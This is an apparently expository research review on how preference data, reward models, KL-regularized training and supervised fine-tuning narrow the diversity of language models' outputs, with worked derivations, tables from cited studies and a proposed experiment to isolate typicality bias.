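When asked which was more creative, both base models preferred an intact story to its scrambled copy, but every trained judge failed this check. The three trained OLMo-2 judges and Zephyr's DPO judge mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge confidently chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

The wording of the question caused the failure. The judges still failed when the researchers put the question into each SFT model's usual chat format, but they passed when the researchers replaced "creative" with "better". Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that Zephyr's SFT judge treats "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text is good. Random word order is about as unusual as text can be. Favoring unusual text is the opposite of typicality bias. A developer who used such a judge to label data for creativity could end up rewarding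 nonsense, or recording little more than the order in which the responses appeared.

Training also made the judges in both families favor longer stories more strongly when asked about creativity. For OLMo-2, it increased the average gap between a judge's answers in the two display orders from 0.15 to 0.37. None of the judges reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt, even when asked which story was better.

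The results may not hold for the judges that large developers use, because the researchers tested only two model families and seven billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. They also cut stories off after 220 tokens, so some ended mid-sentence. Because no judge read its own family's stories, the experiment doesn't test self-preference.

### Reward models and common words

Researchers can study a reward model's preferences directly by examining its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens per model. One model ranked "LOVE" near the top, and another ranked "freedom" first. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place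 of "greatest".

More common English words tended to get higher scores. But positive words are also more common, as Zajonc found in 1968, and they are better answers to two of the three questions. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's emotional tone.

| Question | Models that scored common words reliably higher | Same, with emotional tone held constant |
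|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The effect mostly disappears for "best" but remains for "worst", where common words are not especially good answers. Christian and colleagues liken it to the mere exposure effect and suggest that it comes from the base models that developers use to build reward models. If so, a reward model could favor common text even when the raters who produced its training data did not, and collecting better preference data would not fully remove the problem.

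One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models score in training, and a word's frequency in English is not the same as its probability after a particular question. The model that rated "LOVE" highly also gave high scores to "felicity" and to "sonder", a word invented in 2012. The finding makes a bias toward typical responses more plausible but does not measure it.

### Scores for responses that people like equally

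For open-ended requests, it matters how a reward model scores responses that people consider about equally good, but most preference datasets have too few raters per response to show this. HelpSteer3, for example, has about three. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) reports 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts from real users, and comparisons by 25 people for each of 500 pairs of responses. One prompt asked for a metaphor about time. When 25 models answered it 50 times each, most answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group described time as a weaver.

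Researchers compared people's average ratings with three kinds of automatic score: the perplexity of the response under 56 language models, the output of six reward models, and the ratings of four AI judges, including GPT-4o. All three kinds matched people's ratings less closely among responses of similar quality and among those that raters disagreed about most.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems fail to recognize that several answers can be equally good. Part of the drop is a statistical effect, however. Correlations shrink whenever a sample covers a narrower range, even if the scoring system is no worse. If r is the correlation over all responses, and the selected responses have k times the original spread in human ratings, the expected correlation is:

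```
new correlation = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

r = 0.5, k = 0.5:   0.25 / √0.8125 = 0.28
```

In this invented example, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.28 although the scores follow human ratings exactly as closely as before. The researchers tried several ways of selecting similar responses and always found a drop, but any selection for similar quality narrows the range. They also didn't test whether the more predictable of two equally liked responses gets a higher score.

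A reward model's errors matter more when people see little difference between the responses. Suppose raters like a river metaphor and a fresher one equally on average, but the reward model scores the river metaphor 0.3 higher. Training will then favor the river metaphor, even though raters don't prefer it on average.

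## How could a small preference for the typical collapse a model's outputs?

Raters only slightly prefer predictable text. The HelpSteer estimate implies that the more probable of two equally correct responses should win about 57% of the time, which seems far too weak a preference to make an assistant tell the same coffee joke five times in a row. Zhang and colleagues argue that training amplifies this preference, and they support the argument with a short derivation. The algebra is correct, but its typicality weight α measures something different from the α they estimated from HelpSteer.

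### From the reward formula to an exponent

When a model is trained to maximize reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other model does better. Scale these products so that they add up to 1, and call the result the target model. Let Z be the scaling factor. For any model q, the quantity that training maximizes equals:

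```
β × [ log Z − KL(q ‖ target model) ]
```

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the target model gets the highest possible value.

Zhang and colleagues take the starting model to be the base model and insert their reward formula for r. Writing p for a response's probability under the base model:

```
trained probability  ∝  p × exp( [ r_true + α log p + ε ] / β )
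                     =  p × p^(α/β) × exp( r_true / β ) × exp( ε / β )
                     ∝  p^γ × exp( r_true / β ),      where γ = 1 + α/β
```

The noise factor drops out because it is the same for every response to a prompt. If raters have no typicality bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so training reweights the base model only by usefulness. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) derives a special case for a different purpose. Its reward is only the base model's log-likelihood, which amounts to setting α to 1, and its exponent, 1 + 1/β, matches the formula.

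A second way to see where the exponent comes from is to split the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty combines a bonus for entropy, which is a measure of variety, with a bonus for text that the starting model finds probable. Both have weight β. Typicality bias adds α to only one of them:

```
quantity to maximize  =  average r_true  +  β × entropy  +  (α + β) × average log p
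```

Without the bias, the bonus for probable text and the bonus for variety balance exactly at the base model's own mix of responses. The bias makes the weight on probable text larger than the weight on variety, and γ is the ratio of the two, (α + β)/β.

### Equally good answers

The effect is easiest to see by comparing two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the optimum as a ratio of probabilities. With typicality bias added, their formula becomes:

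```
log( trained y1 / trained y2 )  =  γ × log( p1 / p2 )  +  [ r_true(y1) − r_true(y2) ] / β
```

When the two responses are equally useful, the last term is zero, so if γ is 1, their odds stay the same as in the base model, however weak the penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) checked this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, using a toy problem with 100 possible actions in which two separate blocks of actions earned the same reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept both blocks at every positive KL penalty. So at the optimum, a tie alone doesn't cause collapse, and typicality bias matters because it breaks the tie.

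In a made-up example, suppose a base model generates four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Police report | Latte | Cold brew | Espresso | Chance that two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 30% |
| γ = 2 (α equals β) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 39% |
| γ = 5 (α is four times β) | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 66% |

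For γ = 2, squaring each probability gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which are then divided by their sum, 0.30. The police-report joke starts out four times as likely as the espresso joke, and becomes 16 times as likely at γ = 2 and 1,024 times as likely at γ = 5. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that no response's probability ever reaches zero while the penalty is positive, but at γ = 5 a user would have to ask about 1,300 times, on average, to get the espresso joke.

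A less typical response can still overtake a more typical one if it is useful enough. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one response earned a reward of 0.75 and a better but less probable one earned 1.0. The gap between their log probabilities under the starting model was 1.9. Their formula predicts that the better response overtakes the other once β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. The simulation's reward had no typicality bias. Adding one lowers the threshold by exactly α, so with α at 0.05 the better response would need β below 0.08, and with α at 0.14 it would never overtake at any β. In principle, then, the bias can hold back better responses as well as decide between equally good ones.

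GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to undo the concentration. They give every response above a quality threshold a reward that rises as its starting probability falls, with a typicality weight of −β. This makes γ zero and would give the four jokes a probability of 0.25 each. Because this reward replaces the learned rewards of those responses, it would also remove any typicality bias among them.

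### Whole responses and average tokens

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with Llama as the base model. With β at 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7, and the model would answer 87% of requests with the police-report joke. But the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, while the estimate of α is for the average log-likelihood per token.

Total and per-token log-probability can predict very different preferences. Suppose the four jokes are each 20 tokens long. The police-report joke and the espresso joke have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so their log-probabilities differ by 1.39 nats in total but only 0.07 nats per token. With α at 0.57, raters would choose the police-report joke 69% of the time if the reward used the total, and 51% of the time if it used the per-token average, which is what Zhang and colleagues measured in HelpSteer.

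To use the estimate properly, the reward has to contain α × (log p)/N, where N is the number of tokens. If all the responses have the same length, the derivation goes through as before with a different exponent:

```
γ  =  1 + α / (β × N)

α = 0.57, β = 0.1, N = 20:     1 + 0.57/2   =  1.29
α = 0.57, β = 0.1, N = 200:    1 + 0.57/20  =  1.03
```

At 1.29, the four jokes get probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07, and the chance that two requests get the same joke rises from 30% to 32%. At 1.03, the probabilities match the base model's to two decimal places. This correction and the other figures in this comparison are new calculations based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate, not results from their paper.

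The number of tokens appears in the exponent because a preference measured per token adds the same reward to a short answer as to a long one, while the KL penalty it has to overcome grows with length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually apply the reward once, at the end of a response, and spread the KL penalty over its tokens. If responses differ in length, there is no single γ, because the bias affects short responses more strongly.

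As of October 2026, nobody appears to have raised this mismatch in print. Zhang and colleagues derive γ in one section of their preprint's appendix and fit α per token in another, without reconciling the two. The version submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations has the same derivation and fit. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version does not mention the issue.

The mismatch also affects Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why their prompting method works. They assume that the trained model has collapsed completely and returns only the base model's most probable response. They admit that the assumption is coarse and justify it by observing that assistants repeat themselves. Assistants may well do so, but an exponent of 1.29 does not produce that repetition.

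A weaker KL penalty changes the result considerably:

| KL penalty β | γ with α applied to the whole response | γ at 20 tokens | γ at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 1.003 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 3.85 | 1.29 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 29.5 | 3.85 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, even the corrected exponent would make the assistant tell the police-report joke almost every time, so the mismatch doesn't refute the hypothesis for every developer. The conclusion depends on β, which most companies don't publish. Its value also has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. The estimate of α is on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a developer who halves all the rewards before training doubles the effective penalty.

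A very weak penalty raises a different problem for the argument because it amplifies every difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, at β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a response 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as an equally probable rival. Zhang and colleagues say that approximately equal true usefulness is enough for typicality to determine the output. But for the police-report and espresso jokes, the measured bias is worth a reward of 0.04. If the espresso joke were more useful by that amount, it would win 51% of comparisons on usefulness alone and cancel the bias at any β. Real jokes differ by more than that, and a model trained with almost no penalty would collapse onto the joke with the highest total reward, which need not be the most typical one.

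### Collapse onto a kind of response

A model's style can change a lot even when the exponent is near 1. Suppose a starting model writes conventional and fresher stories equally often, and the two kinds are equally useful. If the conventional stories average 0.62 nats per token higher in log-probability, the usual gap between responses in the matched HelpSteer pairs, the bias gives them a reward advantage of 0.57 × 0.62, or 0.35. With β at 0.1, training multiplies their odds by exp(3.5), or about 34, and raises their share of the output from 50% to 97%.

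Length makes no difference here because the exponent falls as stories get longer, while the gap between their total log-likelihoods grows at the same rate. The jokes' overall probabilities barely changed because their per-token probabilities were so close.

Two stories from one model will often differ by less than 0.62. With a gap of 0.2, the conventional stories would still make up about 76% of the output, even though raters would prefer them in only 53% of comparisons.

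The assistant would write many different conventional stories, because those with the same average log-likelihood keep their original odds relative to one another. If the reward formula holds, the measured bias therefore better explains an assistant whose stories all feel conventional than one that repeats a single text, as with the five identical coffee jokes. The bias could still contribute to repetition if the base model has few conventional responses to a prompt and many unusual ones.

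### Where the assumptions can fail

The exponent describes the best possible result of training, which developers don't necessarily reach. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) explain that most reinforcement-learning methods approximate the gradient of the objective, while DPO and a few others fit the optimum directly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence, so a model usually stays fairly close to where it started. Stopping early would normally leave more variety than the formula predicts.

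Training can also overshoot the optimum, concentrating a model's outputs more than the ideal solution would. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols drawn from an alphabet of three. The nine of 27 possible sequences whose last symbol matched the first earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. The model he trained chose the last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it could not represent the ideal solution, which keeps all nine in their original proportions. It learned to repeat symbols instead. At β = 0.2, three sequences made up 97% of its output, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence did.

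All nine correct sequences earned the same reward, so no typicality bias was involved. Dymetman also found collapse at weak penalties when the model could represent the ideal solution, because the training path concentrated on a few answers early. Real language models are far more flexible than his, and he offers the mechanism as a qualitative prediction. But his result means a collapsed assistant is weak evidence of a positive α, since the same training could cause collapse without one.

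Some developers remove the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that report better performance without it, and Matrenok and colleagues mention the practice for tasks with checkable answers. The formula for γ no longer applies when β is zero. Dymetman points out that with β at zero, if several answers tie for the highest reward, a model that always gives one of them scores as well as a model that varies among them. Adding any positive α, however small, would break the tie and leave the most typical of those answers as the only optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. If so, typicality bias may matter more for which answer the model settles on than for whether it settles on one.

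Strengthening the penalty reduces γ, but it also reduces the influence of usefulness, which the formula also divides by β. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model, using tasks with checkable answers. On one planning task, the model trained with the strongest penalty had a diversity score of 0.93, close to the untrained model's 0.91, and solved 83% of problems at least once in eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut that success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that has the model rehearse varied solutions it found earlier.

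The derivation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' rewards exactly. The formula divides any error in a response's score by β, just as it does α. If the errors favor common text, as some reward models' scores for single words do, they add to the effective α. If they are unrelated to typicality, they push the assistant toward arbitrary responses. With β at 0.1, overrating one of the four jokes by 0.1 makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, whereas the measured bias raises the odds of the police-report joke over the latte joke by about 9%. Ordinary reward-model error could therefore affect which joke the assistant favors more than typicality bias does.

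When training starts from the SFT model, as it often does, the base model only measures typicality, and the formula becomes:

```
trained probability  ∝  SFT probability × p^(α/β) × exp( r_true / β )
```

This doesn't have to reduce variety. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has reversed the base model's ranking, so that the SFT model tells the four jokes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If α applies to the whole response and equals β, the trained model tells them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which is more even. That example is extreme, since an SFT model usually inherits much of the base model's ranking. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more diverse than its training data, depending on the model and the dataset. If the SFT model has already narrowed, the trained model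 starts from that narrower range, and the formula would wrongly attribute that loss of variety to raters.

Finally, α may not be constant. If liking follows an inverted U, with a preferred level of surprise s* and a penalty c for departing from it, the trained model becomes:

```
trained probability  ∝  starting probability × exp( r_true / β ) × exp( −(c/β) × (s − s*)² )
```

With c at 0.5 and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a response one nat per token away from s*, relative to an equally useful response at s*, by about 0.007, whether the response is a cliché or a baffling joke. The assistant would mostly produce moderately predictable text, and its responses could sound alike even though raters dislike clichés. Equally useful responses with the same level of surprise would keep their original odds relative to each other, so the assistant could still tell different jokes in that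 uniform style.

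## How much of the lost diversity comes from preference data?

Preference data can directly reduce the variety of a model's outputs only in the training stages that use it. Supervised fine-tuning comes before those stages, so researchers can use the checkpoints that some developers publish to measure how much variety is lost before raters' choices could have any effect.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

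Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen Olmo 3 models: one base model and the checkpoints from three lines of training that start from it.

- **Think** models first imitate about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then go through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- **Instruct** models start from the Think model as it stood after SFT. They imitate another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and then go through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same reinforcement learning.
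- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers used four measures of diversity: wording, meaning, logical disagreement between answers, and the effective number of different answers. The table shows diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
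|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's net loss of diversity came at SFT, probably because two teachers write in a narrow range of ways. The broader examples in the Instruct line restored a median of 40% of what Think had lost. DPO then removed much more from the Instruct model than from the Think model, since the Instruct model had more left after SFT.

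DPO therefore accounts for about 6% of the net loss in the Think line and 35% in the Instruct line. Even the larger share is weak evidence about human taste, because Karouzos and colleagues mention no human raters. They describe the preference pairs as a mixture of pairs judged by GPT models and pairs made with Delta Learning, which matches a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's.

Preference data could account for more of the lost diversity than these shares, for two reasons. The stages always come in the same order, and both lines end with about the same diversity, so a model that kept more variety through SFT might lose more of it at DPO. Preference data could also act indirectly through SFT. GPT-4 and the other models that wrote the Instruct examples had already been through post-training, and if raters' choices narrowed those models' outputs, Olmo 3 learned to imitate the narrower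 outputs.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the drop remained among correct answers. It was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another. Stories have no correct answer to filter by. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the finished Think and Instruct models, yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but the judge did not prefer their stories to the base model's.

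### Why other studies blame a different stage

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the lost diversity to DPO. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten answers were close variants. The count for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, was zero at the base stage, three after SFT and eight after DPO. This count misses partial narrowing, such as from eight kinds of answer to two. Liu's other measure, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, gives stronger support. It fell from 1.175 nats to 1.055 at SFT and to 0.776 at DPO, so DPO caused about 70% of the drop.

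Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, blames SFT. Parikh gave models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one word and sampled 20 answers per prompt at each stage. Three of the studies that tested the Tülu 3 family got very different results:

| Study | Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | Variety of meaning in poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
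| Liu | Tülu 3, 8 billion | Questions with ten similar answers | 0% | 0% | 0.5% (includes reinforcement learning) |
| Parikh | Tülu 3, 8 billion | Entropy of one-word answers, in bits | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

The disagreement comes largely from differences in tasks and measures. One-word answers leave little room for style, and TruthfulQA answers rarely collapse completely in this family. Poems, the closest of the three to the coffee joke, narrowed at both stages.

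DPO's share of the loss also depends on how the loss is counted. In Zhang and colleagues' poem experiment, SFT caused 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost by the end of DPO, or 71%, and DPO caused the other 29%. But SFT left the model with 46% of the base model's variety, and DPO left it with 52% of what remained, so each stage cut variety roughly in half. The two stages also removed similar proportions in the Olmo 3 Instruct line, where 62% of the variety survived SFT and 63% of the remainder survived DPO. Preference training therefore strongly narrows the outputs of some models, even though it comes too late to cause most of the total loss.

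SFT doesn't have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how often two answers to the same prompt coincide in a model and in a human population. On social surveys, three of four post-trained models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough further fine-tuning on people's answers, all four came close to the human rate. On coding problems, some models started out less varied than human programmers and others more varied, and fine-tuning moved both toward the human level. Fine-tuning has this effect because, as the paper proves, a model's rate of repetition must approach that of its training examples as its distribution approaches theirs. This suggests that a large loss of diversity during SFT comes from narrow examples, or from too few of them, rather than from imitation itself.

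### What the base model already favors

Post-training may instead expose a narrowness that pretraining created. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

To find out whether SFT had created the similarity, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still settled on a favorite image for four of the five, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again:

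- When the added metaphor used the image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers.
- When it used the model's sixth most common image, the image appeared in 1% to 12%.
- When it used an odd image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river.

SFT can introduce convergence as well as amplify it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify, but their own model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the data. Parikh found another habit that SFT appears to have introduced. Asked to "pick a word", the base version of Olmo 3.1 never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after SFT it gave that answer 14% of the time. In the SFT data, a simulated random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, though Parikh presents this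 only as a correlation. Preference training then made the answer less common, with the rate falling to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

Still, most of the evidence suggests that SFT settles on something the base model already favored. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, had two model families make random choices, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, after 100 differently worded openings. The base models' favorite outcomes varied with the opening. After SFT, every opening led to nearly the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the outcomes that were already most common after SFT. Parikh found that in 56% to 68% of categories, base models' top-ranked answer was also the most popular answer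 among 105 finished models, compared with 17% expected by chance.

These results weaken one apparent argument for the typicality-bias hypothesis, which is that assistants often converge on the base model's most probable outputs, as we would expect if raters favor probable text. This convergence also appears after SFT, before any rater has compared the assistants' responses. In the two small model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested, text had also become more predictable by that point.

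Pretraining can't be the whole explanation either. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base model. One gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and the other did so in seven. A base model may determine which answer is most common, but later training strongly affects how often the assistant gives it.

### An objective that favors the majority

Even the diversity lost during DPO does not have to come from biased data. According to Liu, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2024 that training with a KL penalty can cause "preference collapse" even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the police-report joke to the latte joke because they find it funnier. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and if the starting model tells both jokes equally often, training raises those odds to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 1, the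 assistant tells the police-report joke 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1, and it tells that joke 98% of the time, even though the data recorded the minority's taste accurately. Matching the raters also requires a starting model that favors neither joke. If the model starts out telling the police-report joke four times as often, the odds become 6 to 1 even with β at 1, and the assistant tells it 86% of the time. Slocum and colleagues (2025) also trace the overweighting of majority opinions to the KL penalty, and they propose separate controls for its two parts, the bonus for variety and the bonus for probable text.

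Typicality bias and the objective's amplification of majority preferences are competing explanations for the same part of the lost diversity. The objective amplifies whatever most raters prefer, even if it is strange, whereas typicality bias favors the conventional response even when raters find an unconventional one equally good. They can also work together, since a slight bias toward the conventional response would create a majority for the objective to amplify.

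### Averaging over different tastes

Pooling the choices of people with different tastes can favor conventional responses even if nobody likes them for being conventional. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare four coffee jokes. One group loves absurd jokes, one loves dark jokes and one loves obscure wordplay. Three of the jokes each suit one group, and the fourth is the familiar pun about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. Each group ranks its own kind of joke first, the pun second and the other two jokes tied for last.

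If three equal groups of raters each have a different favorite among an absurd joke, a dark joke and an obscure joke, and all three groups rank a pun second, the pun wins every pairwise comparison. Each of the other jokes gets votes only from the group that likes it best, while the other two groups vote for the pun. The pun therefore wins two to one each time, even though nobody ranks it first.

| | Against the pun | Against each other unusual joke | Average win rate |
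|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | | 67% | 67% |
| Each unusual joke | 33% | 50% | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly, with the pun's reward 0.69 higher than the others'. If the starting model produces all four jokes equally often, training with β at 1 raises the pun's share from 25% to 40%. With β at 0.5 it reaches 57%, and with β at 0.1 it exceeds 99%.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a general result from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). When a developer pools choices from raters who apply different criteria, the reward model effectively ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on average across voters. A response that many people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that a minority loves.

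The pun is a reasonable compromise if the assistant can give only one answer to everybody, because it is everyone's second choice. The loss of diversity comes from treating the groups as one person with one taste. Recruiting raters with more varied tastes would strengthen the effect if the developer still pooled their choices. With ten groups instead of three, the pun would win each comparison by nine to one.

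This mechanism could produce a positive typicality weight in a regression like the one on HelpSteer. If the pun is also the most probable joke under the base model, the more probable joke wins two-thirds of the comparisons between the pun and the other jokes. If four in ten comparisons in a dataset had this structure and the rest were evenly split, the more probable response would win about 57% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the HelpSteer estimate. No one has shown that HelpSteer has this structure, but the regression could not detect it.

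Analyzing each rater separately wouldn't solve the problem, because each rater in the example also chooses the pun over two of the three unusual jokes. Researchers would need to know each rater's taste and pair the pun with that person's favorite kind of joke. The pun should lose if averaging is responsible, but do better than raters' stated tastes predict if they are drawn to the familiar.

### What recovered diversity does and doesn't show

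Zhang and colleagues present their prompting method, which asks for several responses with a probability for each, as a remedy suggested by their theory. In the Tülu 3 poem experiment, the model after DPO produced 23.8% of the base model's diversity with ordinary requests and about 66.8% with their prompt. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that, also without retraining, writing the story with placeholders and then requesting sets of character names in a similar way cut the rate of repeated names by an average of 89% across 20 models.

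These results show that post-training leaves much of a model's variety intact but hard to reach with an ordinary request. They don't show why it is hard to reach. Narrow SFT examples, an objective that favors the majority's preferences, and averaging over different people's tastes could each make an unusual joke less likely without removing the model's ability to write it.

The timing of the gain is particularly hard to attribute to raters. Zhang and colleagues' prompt gave a diversity of around 30% at every stage of post-training. Ordinary requests gave 20.8% after SFT, so the prompt was already recovering about nine points before the model had trained on any preference data. After DPO, the gap grew to about 20 points. The prompt therefore recovers diversity lost at both stages, and its effect can't be used to separate the two losses.

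Much of the gain also comes from asking for several answers at once. On a separate joke task, averaged over several models, semantic diversity was 30.0% when the user asked for one joke, 58.8% when the user asked for a list, and 62.5% when the user also asked for probabilities. The list alone accounted for almost nine-tenths of the improvement. A model writing a list has its earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them, which would help whatever had caused the repetition. For poems, the list accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement, so asking for probabilities contributed a larger share.

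Some prompts only replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, they gave four different answers. When asked for an unusual fruit, they gave twelve, but 78% of the responses were durian or rambutan. In the Olmo 3 experiments, Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which restored almost no diversity and made the models less accurate on hard tasks.

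### The experiment that would settle the question

Comparing training stages can't isolate typicality bias, because each new stage changes both the data and the training method. A direct test would train the same model twice, once on ordinary preference data and once on the same data with the typicality component removed. Everything else would stay the same, including the SFT checkpoint, the KL penalty and the amount of training.

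Researchers who use a reward model could estimate the typicality weight per token, as Zhang and colleagues did, and subtract its contribution from every reward. They would have to keep the spread of rewards the same with and without the subtraction, since a smaller spread would itself preserve variety. With DPO, they could reweight the pairs so that when two responses are equally good, the more probable one wins only half the time. A third model, trained after a similar-sized adjustment for an unrelated feature, would show whether any such change to the data increases variety. Testing the claim about people would require pairs judged by human raters.

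The researchers would then compare the models' diversity at equal quality. If the poem experiment gave 10.8% with ordinary data and 15.8% with the corrected data, typicality bias would account for half of the ten points lost at DPO and about 14% of the total loss since the base model. Even if the correction recovered all ten points, the bias would explain only 29% of the total loss. The correction would have little to recover if the starting model's answers were already alike, so researchers should repeat the test from a checkpoint fine-tuned on more varied examples. Parikh proposes a similar test for SFT, in which researchers would fine-tune a base model with and without the artificial examples that contain the overused word.

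## How can preference data be collected so that it rewards novelty and covers the range of tastes?

Collecting more preference data in the usual way would not make assistants' responses more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a larger dataset would still contain raters' preference for conventional responses. A developer could instead change the responses people compare, the people who compare them or the question they answer. They could also use judgments that people have already made for other reasons, or correct the rewards afterwards.

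### The responses people compare

Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. If every joke in a candidate set is about the police report, raters cannot show a preference for any other kind. This team, mostly at Meta, is separate from the team that proposed the typicality-bias hypothesis.

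The researchers first measured how much people's tastes differ. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and picked one of four responses. One was an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

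Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and the opposite choice 0, and a person's average on each dimension gave their position. In every country people clustered around the middle, but many fell clearly into each of the four corners.

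21 models answered the same prompts as the people, and a GPT-4o judge placed their answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' positions were in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people had positions at least as high as the lowest model position on both dimensions. That figure is imprecise because each person answered only about 14 prompts on these dimensions, so chance would spread people out somewhat. But chance can't explain why all 21 models landed in the same corner.

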